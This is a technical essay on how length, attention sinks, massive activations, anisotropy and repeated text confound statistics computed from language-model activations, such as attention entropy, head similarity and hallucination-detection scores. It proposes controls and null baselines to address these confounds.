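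Some of the growth reflects a real spreading of attention, but this too can happen whatever the text contains. A head uses softmax to turn scores into weights, taking the exponential of each visible token's score and dividing by the total. If there are $n$ visible tokens and their scores differ by at most 3, no token's weight can exceed $e^3/n$, so the entropy is at least $\log n - 3$. This lower bound has no effect at 16 tokens, but it forces the entropy above 3.9 at 1,024 tokens and above 10.8 at a million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that entropy divided by $\log n$ approaches 1 as the text grows, as long as the scores stay within fixed bounds.

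The usual remedy is to divide entropy by $\log n$, so that uniform attention scores 1 at every length. But this can make a head appear more focused later in the text when its behavior hasn't changed. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over the last 8 tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$, or 2.08, from position 8 onward. Dividing by $\log n$ gives 0.75 at position 16 and 0.30 at position 1,024. Raw entropy avoids this error, but it rises with position for a head that attends evenly to all the tokens so far. A model can contain both kinds of head, so no single formula corrects all of them.

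Tokens with the same number of visible tokens can be compared without correction if the texts fit in the model's context window, the length of text it was trained to handle. *Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling* (2025) found that attention entropy rises significantly when the input exceeds that window. The paper also found lower entropy in the middle layers than in the first and last ones, so an average over all layers combines quite different values.

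Length also affects head similarity, because any two heads partly agree at the start of a text, where few tokens are visible. If two heads each put all their weight on a randomly chosen visible token, the expected cosine between their patterns is 0.21 for a 16-token text and 0.007 for a 1,024-token text. A researcher who compared short answers with long ones could mistake this drop for a loss of unity. Researchers can separate length from content by cutting a single text to several lengths, as the blog post *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers* does with a Wikipedia paragraph. The post also withholds judgment on one of its findings, about clusters in GPT-2's attention, because the rule that tokens can attend only backwards may produce such clusters by itself.

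### Attention sinks

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues described a pattern they called the attention sink, in which a token, usually the first, receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that the pattern persists even in sequences of random tokens.

Attention sinks can make very different heads look alike. Suppose two heads each put 90% of their weight on the first token and the other 10% on different later tokens. Their weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.988. Without the first token, the cosine similarity is 0. If the later tokens carry the content, the high similarity reflects only the heads' shared attention to the first token.

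The effect on entropy is just as large. If a sink takes a share $s$ of the weight, the entropy splits into two parts,

$$H = h(s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(s) = -s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s),$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the remaining weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. With 90% on the sink and the rest spread evenly over 8 tokens, the entropy is 0.53. With 50% on the sink and the rest spread over the same 8 tokens in the same way, it is 1.73. A researcher who reads the difference as wider attention to the content would be wrong, since only the sink's share has changed.

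To investigate what causes attention sinks, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained language models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. One change gave each attention head a gate that scales the head's output according to the current token. Their measure of how common sinks are fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, and the model predicted text as well as before. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put that weight somewhere. The result supports the view that heads without a gate put it on the sink, where it has little effect on their output.

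In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed heads one at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and tested the models on a multiple-choice exam. Removing a head that put most of its weight on the first token consistently made little difference. Two such heads may therefore be highly similar because both are nearly idle, and that similarity is poor evidence that a model is integrated. The weight on the first token, called the sink, may still indicate when a head is active, so a researcher who drops the sink should report its weight separately.

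Training and architecture also change the size of the effect. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, changing only the learning rate moved the sink measure between 18.6% and 51.5%. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of similar size on the same data and traced differences in their sinks and attention distributions to specific architectural features. A difference in entropy between two models may therefore reflect their training or architecture.

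Removing the first token helps, but it may not remove every sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation can also attract heavy attention. It reports that the first token can still receive a substantial share of attention in DeepSeek-V4, even though that model has a learned parameter meant to absorb the surplus. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found sinks that form at later tokens, and in one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they emerge only at layer 22. Measuring how much attention each token receives in each layer is safer than assuming where the sinks are.

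The order of operations also matters. A study of image models, *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), computes the softmax over all tokens and then discards the special token before comparing heads. For entropy, the researcher must also rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. The resulting entropy is unreliable when the sink receives nearly all the attention, because it then depends on how a head distributes perhaps a thousandth of its attention.

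### A study that tried several definitions of entropy

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* tested whether its interpretation of attention entropy survived a change of formula. Its team wanted to know whether some tokens are more useful for learning than others. They trained Qwen3 models to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, in which the reward for a correct final answer affects every token in the response. For each token, they averaged the attention weights of all heads in one middle layer, computed the entropy of the result and divided it by the logarithm of the number of visible positions. They then ranked tokens by entropy within each response, to avoid comparing short responses with long ones, and called the lowest fifth "anchors" and the highest fifth "explorers".

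One possible interpretation was that anchors attend to nearby text and explorers to distant text. The team checked this with four definitions of entropy. For each one, they measured how many positions accounted for a fixed share of a token's attention, and how far back that attention reached.

| Definition of entropy | Which group needs more positions | Which group attends farther back |
|---|---|---|
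| Divided by log of visible positions | Explorers | Anchors, slightly |
| Raw | Explorers | Explorers, by a wide margin |
| Raw, first 512 response tokens only | Explorers | Explorers, by much less |
| Raw, 256 largest weights only | Explorers | Little difference |

The result for distance reversed when the team stopped dividing by the logarithm, and the gap shrank when they left out late tokens. They concluded that part of the gap came from the number of visible positions. They therefore interpreted attention entropy only as a measure of how concentrated a token's attention is, and said that researchers should not use it to measure distance or a token's importance.

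The result they kept, that entropy agrees with the number of positions needed to reach a fixed share of the total weight, is less surprising than the one they gave up. Both describe how spread out the same weights are, so the two measures should agree under almost any definition. Their agreement confirms that the code works and that the result doesn't depend on a single formula, but it adds little about what the model is doing.

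A more serious gap is that all four definitions include the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Some anchors may simply be tokens that attend mostly to this sink. That would also help explain why anchors seem to attend slightly farther back under the default definition, since the first token is the most distant one available. Repeating the analysis without the first token would test this.

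The training experiments are stronger evidence that the groups differ in some way that matters. Training on anchors alone was stable but levelled off early, whereas training on explorers alone collapsed in five of eight runs. Position does not easily explain this difference. Training on the first fifth of each response taught the model almost nothing, and training on the last fifth did better but stayed well below training on every token. Attention entropy is also not the same as uncertainty about the next token, since the two had a correlation of only −0.19 over 97,995 tokens.

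The team then kept all the tokens and shifted the emphasis from low-entropy to high-entropy ones during training. The average score on four mathematical benchmarks rose from 34.4 to 37.2. The team's theory supports this order, but the reverse order raised the average almost as much, to 36.9. The hardest benchmark, however, improved only with the order the theory supports. On this evidence, a researcher could use attention entropy to weight tokens, but would need other evidence to explain why it works.

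### Norm growth and massive activations

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to lengthen from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the residual norm grows by about 4.5% per layer through much of the network, so the vectors are nearly five times as long at layer 41 as at layer 5. Not all models follow this pattern, but *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth with depth as well known in models that normalise the input to each block, and lists several designs that restrain it. The growth also complicates comparisons between models of different depths. Muhtar and colleagues trained models that differed only in their number of layers (12, 16, 24 or 32), and the last layer's activations had higher variance in the deeper models.

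Norm growth also affects cosines between layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the existing vector. The cosine between the states before and after is 0.89 if the existing vector has length 20, and 0.999 if it has length 200. A high cosine between neighbouring late layers is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer has stopped changing, because the layers may be adding updates as large as before to a longer vector.

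The length of the text can also affect the norm. A head that attends evenly to many tokens averages their vectors, and if the vectors are unrelated, much of their variation cancels. Muhtar and colleagues show that, under this simplifying assumption, the variance of the output is inversely proportional to the number of tokens. An average over 100 unrelated vectors is typically about a tenth as long as one of them.

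A few tokens also have enormous values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. Mingjie Sun and colleagues named these "massive activations" in 2024, and the *Spike* paper, by a different group, describes how they arise. In Llama 2 7B they appear in the second of 32 layers, persist through the middle of the network, and disappear in the 31st layer, where a block adds nearly equal values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B they do not appear until the seventh of 36 layers. Comparing the two models at layer 5 would therefore mean comparing a layer that has massive activations with one that does not.

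Whether a token produces massive activations depends far more on its position than on its meaning. When Sun and colleagues placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text, more than 98% produced massive activations in every model tested. The same tokens rarely did so later in the text, although periods and newlines can.

Even one such token can dominate a statistic. Suppose the first token has a norm of 3,000 and every other token has a norm of 50. The average norm is 345 for a 10-token text and 80 for a 100-token text, even though the ordinary tokens have the same norm in both. Putting a token with a norm of 1,000 in front of tokens with norms of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 changes the lag-1 autocorrelation from +1 to −0.71. One very long vector also brings matrix entropy close to zero.

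The effect on comparisons between texts may be smaller. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that massive activations stay roughly constant across inputs, so they can dominate the norm while contributing little to its variation. Much of the distortion cancels if two texts have the same length and the same sink tokens, but not if one text is longer or has different punctuation.

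Researchers still disagree about what causes massive activations. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah asked a related question about why some dimensions of the residual stream behave differently from others, even though the mathematics of the architecture gives none of them a special role. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traced massive activations to an abrupt change in one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traced them to a single number in that layer's input and argued that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

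Massive activations often occur at the same tokens as attention sinks, but either can occur without the other. When Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the sink measure fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. A token with an ordinary norm may therefore still be a sink, so researchers have to check for both.

### Unrelated states with a high cosine

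Hidden states tend to point in similar directions, even when they come from unrelated texts. This is called anisotropy, and Ethayarajh measured it in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 in 2019. A large component shared by all the states is enough to produce it, as in the earlier example of two vectors with the same large topic value.

In recent models, even randomly paired hidden states have high cosine similarity. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) covers 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. At the layers examined, the average cosine between random pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. A cosine of 0.95 between two reasoning steps might therefore be high in one model and below the random-pair average in another.

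The same study shows how anisotropy can distort a more elaborate statistic, a previously proposed score for how far a model shares its representations between languages. The score is calculated after discarding the directions in which the hidden states vary least, keeping 98% of the variance. In every high-scoring model, this left only two directions at the layer with the highest score. Holmström and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on the discarded directions identified the language correctly 96% to 99% of the time, so the representations still separated the languages in directions left out of the score. Anisotropy does not necessarily harm a model, since the two model families that transferred best between languages were also among the most anisotropic.

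Researchers can measure the problem directly by averaging the cosine over thousands of random pairs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds a second check, the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors:

$$\mathrm{MNR} = \frac{\left\|\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} h_i\right\|}{\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|h_i\|}.$$

A value near 1 means one shared direction dominates, and a value near 0 means the vectors point in many directions and largely cancel.

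The baseline depends on which vectors researchers compare. *Lost in State Space* (2026), a study of the Mamba architecture, measured the average cosine between ten sentences on unrelated topics. It was 0.9999 for the model's final internal states and 0.45 for its outputs averaged over tokens. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared the contributions that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. For contributions at different tokens, the average cosine was almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The researchers could therefore treat −0.1 as unusually low, which the cosine formula alone would not have justified.

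One correction subtracts the average hidden state before taking the cosine, and another subtracts the baseline cosine afterwards. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which found baselines above 0.90 in several Qwen models, subtracts the baseline separately for each model and layer. If $\mu$ is the baseline, dividing the difference by its maximum, $1-\mu$, gives $(\cos - \mu)/(1-\mu)$. A cosine of 0.97 with a baseline of 0.95 and a cosine of 0.70 with a baseline of 0.50 both become 0.40. But when the baseline is very close to 1, a small error in estimating it can change the result a lot.

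### Measuring with position, length and depth held fixed

The order of these steps matters, because a correction for sinks or depth can't repair a comparison between texts of different lengths.

1. Match positions. Compare tokens that have the same number of visible tokens before them. When the comparison is between two versions of a text, make the replacement sentence the same length in tokens, so that everything after it stays in place. If exact matches are too rare, compare tokens within narrow bands of position.

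2. Fix lengths. Cut all the texts to a common length within the model's context window before averaging, then repeat the analysis at another length. Cutting a text may remove the passage of interest, so choose the length after locating that passage but before looking at the statistic.

3. Drop sinks. Measure the weight that each token receives in each layer, remove the sinks after the softmax, and rescale the remaining weights for entropy. Report how much weight was removed. For norms, autocorrelations and matrix entropy, leave out tokens with massive activations, even if they are not sinks.

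4. Compare within a layer. Express each value relative to the same layer's values on ordinary text, for example as a percentile. For cosines, use the random-pair baseline for that model and layer. Only then average over layers, and show the separate layers as well, since opposite effects can cancel.

5. Show the result both ways, with raw and normalised entropy and with and without sinks. At a single fixed position, dividing by $\log n$ changes every value by the same factor and can't change their order, so a reversal between raw and normalised entropy is a sign that positions or lengths still differ. A result that disappears without the sinks may be a real finding about when heads switch off, but the researcher should then describe it as that and drop the claim about attention to content.

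## How repeated text can pass for coherence or its absence

Two texts of equal length can produce very different activation statistics if one repeats itself. As a sentence recurs, a language model's next-token predictions become more certain, it attends more to the earlier copies, and its hidden states come to resemble earlier ones. This happens whether the sentence is true, false or meaningless. Depending on the statistic, a researcher could mistake the result for confidence, unity or confusion.

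### What repetition does inside a model

Much of the effect comes from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. In "The shop opens at nine. The shop opens at", an induction head processing the last token puts most of its attention weight on "nine", which makes "nine" more likely to come next. The repeats don't have to match exactly. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied models of protein sequences, where repeated segments often differ by a few amino acids. The components that completed inexact repeats included most of those that completed exact ones. These models fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, so this is only indirect evidence about language models.

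A language model becomes more certain of the next token as text repeats. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes a test in which a model read the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" over and over. The probability of each next token rose quickly, then levelled off with the continuation almost fixed. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that next-token entropy also falls from cycle to cycle when small models start repeating text on their own.

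Repetition also changes hidden states. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's activations at the same word in successive cycles of a loop. Their cosine similarity approached 1.0, and the distance between them fell almost to zero. Attention concentrated on the attention sinks at the start and on the most recent tokens, which by then were all repeats.

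Repeating a single word has a more extreme effect. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines this effect in Llama 2. As the word recurs, its residual norm grows until it is close to the very large norm of the text's first token, and it attracts about as much attention as an ordinary sink. Switching off a few neurons lowered the norms of both the first token and the repeats, so their large norms share a cause. A researcher who drops only the first token from such a text may leave hundreds of sinks in place.

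Repetition can even change the sign of lag-1 autocorrelation. Norms of 50, 52, 54 and 56 have an autocorrelation of +1. If the same four values repeat indefinitely, each cycle adds a drop from 56 to 50, and the autocorrelation approaches −0.2.

An activation statistic can respond to repetition in a model's text whatever the cause. Researchers disagree about why models repeat themselves, with some blaming repetitive training text and others blaming copying circuits in the network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that earlier work lacked a broad comparison of independently trained models.

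Loops are common enough to affect results. Duan and colleagues wrote 700 arithmetic and logic problems of kinds that tend to cause them. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model looped on 62% of these problems, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, looped on 5% to 7%. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) used ordinary competition mathematics and had models always choose the most likely next token. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model that produced its training examples. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. A statistic that responded only to repetition would therefore correlate with difficulty and model size, and could easily be mistaken for a measure of how well a model reasons.

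### Four vectors and their copies

A four-token example shows why matrix entropy and the log determinant respond so strongly to repetition. Suppose the tokens' hidden states are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The table of inner products $G$ then has four eigenvalues of 1, and matrix entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. If the sequence is $a, b, a, b$ instead, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Matrix entropy falls to $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the log determinant, which is the sum of the eigenvalues' logarithms, falls to minus infinity.

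Repetition can lower or raise matrix entropy, depending on what the repeated text is compared with. The sequence $a, b$ by itself also has an entropy of 0.69, so repeating it exactly leaves the entropy unchanged. In a real model, the second copy differs slightly from the first because more text precedes it. If each copy has a cosine of 0.9 with its original and differs from it in a direction that none of the other vectors share, the four vectors have an entropy of 0.89. This is lower than the entropy of four unrelated tokens but higher than that of the original pair. *Layer by Layer* reports both effects in Pythia 410M, where a higher share of repeated tokens lowered matrix entropy in the middle layers and longer prompts raised it.

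The hidden score, the log determinant divided by the number of tokens, falls in both comparisons. It is 0 for the pair $a, b$ alone and for four unrelated vectors, but −0.83 for the pair with its near-copies. The score falls because each new token adds the logarithm of its squared distance from the space spanned by the earlier tokens. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.9 has a squared distance of 0.19, whose logarithm is −1.66.

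The same reasoning suggests that the hidden score will tend to fall as any text gets longer, since later tokens have more earlier ones to resemble. *LLM-Check*, the 2024 paper by Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues that introduced the score, divides by the number of tokens to remove the score's "explicit dependence on input-length". This corrects for adding up more terms, but the later terms still tend to be smaller.

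Newer statistics have the same weakness. *D-Score* (2026) counts how many directions in the hidden states are nearly as strong as the strongest one and treats a high count as a sign of false or unsupported text. The count is 4 for the unrelated vectors and 2 for $a, b, a, b$, so repetitive false text could score low and pass as true.

### Five kinds of damage

Yeats and colleagues' study of what hallucination statistics respond to is a good test case because its design mixes repetition with contradiction. They started with 550 correct question-and-answer pairs: 400 multiplications of numbers between 40 and 59, 70 dates of historical events and 80 counts of how often a word appears in a sequence. Each response quoted the question before answering it, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438."

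They then damaged five properties of the answers, at three levels of severity:

- For incorrectness, they shifted the number, by up to 9, 99 or 999 in multiplication and by less in the other subjects.
- For lack of confidence, they inserted "probably", "maybe" or "not". The last of these denies the right answer and expresses no doubt about it.
- For irrelevance, they left the response alone and changed the question in the prompt, at the most severe level to one from another subject.
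- For incoherence, they gave the response two, three or four times, with a wrong number every time except the last.
- For incompleteness, they stopped the response after 90%, 80% or 70% of its length.

The team computed the hidden score, matrix entropy and attention score at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They treated a higher value of each statistic as a sign of damage and reported the highest AUROC.

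Matrix entropy scored perfectly on the most severe incoherence when subjects were pooled, and it reached 0.99 within each subject, so the result did not depend on mixing subjects. The hidden score was 0.00 in each subject and 0.03 in the pooled set of 225 pairs. Yeats and colleagues concluded that matrix entropy is sensitive to incoherent responses and the other two statistics to irrelevant ones. They also noted that an AUROC near zero is a strong response in the opposite direction. Nearly every incoherent answer had a lower hidden score than nearly every correct one, and this was true at every layer, because 0.03 is the highest value at any of them.

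Factual errors were much harder to detect outside multiplication. Counting was the hardest subject, with an AUROC of only 0.53 for the hidden score even on the largest errors. Pooling all three subjects gave an AUROC of 0.57, because their average scores differed and no single threshold worked for all of them. The best layers for detecting errors were the last two for multiplication, but mostly near the middle for history and counting.

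### Normalising against altered answers

To remove the differences between subjects, Yeats and colleagues compared each answer with slightly altered copies of itself, a method they call perturbation normalisation. They located the number in the response and made six copies, adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5 to it. With $f(H)$ as the statistic for the original response and $f(H^1), \dots, f(H^k)$ as its values for the copies, the normalised score is

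$$f^*(H) = \frac{f(H)-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f(H^i)-\mu\right)^2}}, \qquad \mu=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(H^i).$$

Suppose a multiplication answer has a hidden score of 4.7 and its altered copies average 5.0, while a history answer scores 7.7 and its altered copies average 8.0. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for both sets of copies, both answers get a normalised score of −3 despite their very different raw scores. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, and an incorrect one should score about the same as its copies.

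In the pooled set, normalisation raised the AUROC for the mildest errors by 40 points, to 0.96, for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and by 34 points, to 0.89, for the attention score. The copies have the same question and wording as the original and almost the same length, so differences in these cannot explain the gain.

The choice of shifts may have helped, though. Mild counting errors were always off by 1, so one of the six copies always contained the right number. A copy also contained the right answer for about 60% of the mild errors in history and a third of those in multiplication, bringing the overall share to roughly two-thirds of mild errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the normalised hidden score also separated the most severe errors well, and none of their copies contained the right answer. Outside an experiment, someone also has to find the part of the response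 to check and decide which alterations are plausible, which is harder for a sentence than for a number.

### What length and repetition alone would predict

The "incoherent" answers in this study contradicted themselves, repeated themselves and were several times as long as the correct ones. Yeats and colleagues did not separate these three properties. The analysis below is an inference from their design and published figures, not their finding.

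More tokens should raise matrix entropy and lower the hidden score, and near-copies should lower the hidden score further. The attention score is the average logarithm of the weight each token gives itself. It should fall with length because each token's attention is spread over more tokens. For a head that attends evenly, the score is −2.12 in a 20-token text and −3.42 in an 80-token text. Induction heads should lower it further by moving weight to earlier copies.

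The table compares these predictions with the pooled results for the most severe damage of each kind. The numbers are AUROCs, and values above 0.5 mean that damaged answers tended to score higher than correct ones.

| Change | Effect on length and repetition | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated with different numbers | Much longer, many near-copies | Lower (0.03) | Higher (1.00) | Lower (0.08) |
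| Cut short | Shorter | Higher (0.83) | Lower (0.39) | Higher (0.83) |
| Different question in the prompt | One near-copy fewer | Higher (0.94) | Higher (0.81) | Higher (0.96) |
| "Not" inserted | One word longer | Little change (0.69) | Little change (0.59) | Little change (0.66) |
| Wrong number | Almost none | Little change (0.57) | Little change (0.56) | Little change (0.60) |

All nine predictions in the first three rows have the right direction. In the third row, however, the statistics may be responding to a loss of repetition rather than to irrelevance. A correct response quotes its question, so the question appears twice in every undamaged text, and changing it in the prompt removes that repetition.

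Matrix entropy's failure on shortened answers is the most informative result. Removing an answer's ending should raise matrix entropy if it measures damage in general, but lower it if it responds mainly to length. The drop should be clearest where the complete texts are about equally long. In multiplication, where the questions are nearly identical in length, the AUROC was 0.00, so practically every shortened answer had lower entropy than every complete one. The AUROC was 0.50 in counting, where the questions listed between 3 and 12 words, so a shortened answer to a long question could still be longer than a complete answer to a short one. In history, it was 0.33.

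Matrix entropy reached its perfect score for incoherence at the second of the 32 layers, which is probably too early for the model to have detected a contradiction. To do that, it would have to connect each number to the same question and compare the numbers. The number of tokens and the repetition of words, however, affect the hidden states from the start.

Length and repetition don't explain all the results. Inserting "not" in multiplication answers added only one word, yet all three statistics reached an AUROC of 0.99. The normalised results for wrong numbers also show that the internal activity responds to the answer itself. The predictions came after the results, so their success is weaker evidence than if they had been written down first. They still show that the experiment can't distinguish a detector of contradiction from a detector of longer, more repetitive text.

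Results on model-written answers strengthen the case that length explains the scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several detectors on the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. With example answers in the prompt, effective rank, a close relative of matrix entropy, detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.68, while counting the tokens in the answer gave 0.67. Effective rank had a 0.76 correlation with length. Without example answers, a log-determinant score had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

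Researchers also disagree about what a high attention score means. Sriramanan and colleagues treat it as a sign of hallucination, while *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) says that consistently high self-attention suggests a model is "coherently building on its previous inference". A short answer would tend to score high whichever interpretation is right.

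### The missing control

The experiment needs a control that repeats the same answer, to separate contradiction from repetition. The incoherent version gives three wrong products and then 2438, so the control would give 2438 all four times, with otherwise the same wording and length. If matrix entropy measures contradiction, it should be clearly higher for the incoherent version, with an AUROC near 1 between the two, whereas the AUROC should be near 0.5 if it measures length and repetition.

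*The Illusion of Progress* used this kind of control on another model, Mistral 7B, duplicating sentences in its answers without changing the facts. On one set of questions, the apparent AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after four duplications. The labels came from ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and penalises long responses, so the repetition changed which answers counted as wrong.

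Consistent repetition is still slightly too repetitive to be a perfect control, because its copies match in every token while the inconsistent copies differ in the number. By the same reasoning as in the four-vector example, that difference alone could raise matrix entropy a little. A better pair changes one number in each version:

- "In test 12 the answer is 2438. In test 15 the answer is 2438."
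- "In test 12 the answer is 2438. In test 12 the answer is 2451."

Only the second contradicts itself. The researcher could also reword the contradiction without repeating any sentence, and compare it with a consistent paraphrase of the same length. A statistic that measures contradiction should differ between the contradictory and consistent texts in both designs.

If the researcher's definition of coherence includes avoiding needless repetition, a response to repetition is legitimate, but it doesn't support any claim about contradiction.

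### Dealing with repetition in advance

Researchers can measure repetition from the text alone, before looking at any activations. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and a simple repetition rate is the share of n-grams that have already appeared:

$$R_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

A sentence of 12 different tokens, repeated four times, contains 45 four-token runs, of which 12 are distinct, so its repetition rate is 0.73. If the same loop comes at the end of a 1,000-token text with no other repeats, the rate for the whole text is only 0.03. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) describes how n-gram measures shrink when the repetition starts late. Computing the rate in windows of perhaps 100 tokens and reporting the highest value avoids this problem.

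N-gram measures also miss repetition that uses different words. When Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by their hidden states, they found that its reasoning had begun to cycle through the same groups before any sentence recurred word for word. A detector based on hidden states caught 64% to 76% of loops in advance, on average about 35 to 50 sentences early, but it also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses. A low rate of repeated n-grams therefore shows only that the wording is varied, so someone should also read a sample of the texts.

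Researchers can then compare texts with similar repetition rates and lengths. This matters especially for prompts that encourage repetition, such as requests for hundreds of observations about a model's own processing. But texts with equal rates can still involve different internal activity. Mahaut and Franzon had Pythia models produce identical repeated text in two ways, once as a natural continuation and once by showing the pattern twice in the prompt. The model's confidence was high from the first cycle in the natural case but low at first in the other. Some attention heads contributed strongly in only one of the two cases. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes repetition by copying circuits from repetition in which attention collapses onto tokens such as newlines. Comparisons are therefore better when the texts match in how the repetition arose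 as well as how much there is.

Texts that have fallen into a loop usually need a rule for exclusion, and researchers should write it down before computing the statistic. Otherwise they may be tempted to remove only the loops that spoil the result. The published rules differ a lot:

| Source | A response counts as repetitive if |
|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | some 30-token run appears at least 20 times (10 for models not trained to reason at length) |
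| Duan and colleagues, for digits | consecutive repeats of a block of digits exceed 500 tokens in total |
| *Repetition Neurons* (2024) | the same 10-token run appears three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens |

The 12-token sentence repeated four times is repetitive under the rule in *Repetition Neurons*, but not under the rule Pipis and colleagues use, because no 30-token run appears more than twice. A few copies can change matrix entropy, so a study of that measure should use a rule strict enough to catch them. A looser rule may be enough to remove responses that never finish.

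Excluding looping responses can also introduce bias. For the small model that Pipis and colleagues tested, it would discard about half of the responses to the hardest problems and an eighth of those to the easiest, leaving an easier set of problems than the original. Researchers should report how many responses they excluded from each group and repeat the analysis with the loops included. If the result appears only when loops are included, the statistic probably reflects the loops.

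## Choosing baselines that could prove the claim wrong

A head similarity of 0.8 on well-argued essays is weak evidence of coherence without a comparison to text that contains no argument. Such text serves as a null model, which is a system or dataset that lacks the construct and goes through the same analysis. If the null model also scores 0.8, the similarity can't be evidence of coherence.

Different baselines rule out different explanations, so a claim can pass one test and fail another. The table lists the main baselines, ordered roughly from least to most compute. The first three need no further runs of the model.

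| Baseline | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial predictor | Predicts the label from length or repetition alone | The statistic only tracks that feature | Other features of the text |
| Permuted labels | Reassigns the labels at random | Luck | Anything that varies with the label, including length |
| Time-shifted series | Slides one series along the other | Both series merely drift | A third variable that affects the same tokens |
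| Shuffled or matched text | Runs the model on similar text without the property | Length and vocabulary | Whatever else the change removed |
| Randomly initialised networks | Runs the text through untrained copies | Architecture and input alone | Everything the model learned |
| Partly trained checkpoints | Repeats the analysis on earlier versions of the model | Features that the model learned early | Abilities that it learned at the same time |

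### Trivial predictors, permuted labels and shuffled text

A trivial predictor can show that a method doesn't measure what it seems to. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes such a case for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led an image-recognition network to its answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced almost the same maps. Many maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without access to the network. People find edges informative, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected the network's reasoning.

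Permuting the labels shows how often chance would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. Suppose a statistic separates 100 coherent texts from 100 incoherent ones with an AUROC of 0.58. The researcher reassigns the labels at random 999 times and recomputes the AUROC each time. If 24 of the reassignments do at least as well, the p-value is (1 + 24)/1,000, or 0.025. This test does not rule out length as the explanation, because random reassignment also breaks the link between the labels and length. If the incoherent texts are longer, a statistic that measures only length can also get a low p-value. Reassigning labels only among texts of similar length controls for this.

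Shuffling the words of an essay keeps its length and vocabulary but destroys its grammar, its argument and any repeated phrases. If a statistic changes, any of these losses could be the cause. Shuffling whole sentences is a better baseline for coherence because it keeps each sentence's grammar and any repeated sentences. Matched pairs that differ in a single number, like those in the previous section, are better still, but someone has to write them.

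### Two series that drift together

Some claims relate two series within one text, for example that the residual norm rises at tokens where the model is uncertain. If both series change slowly, neighbouring tokens provide nearly the same evidence, but a standard significance test counts them as independent. Suppose two unrelated series of 1,000 tokens each have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, with each value depending only on the one before. Their correlation varies by chance as much as it would with about 105 independent tokens, and a standard test at the 5% level would find a significant correlation in about half of such pairs.

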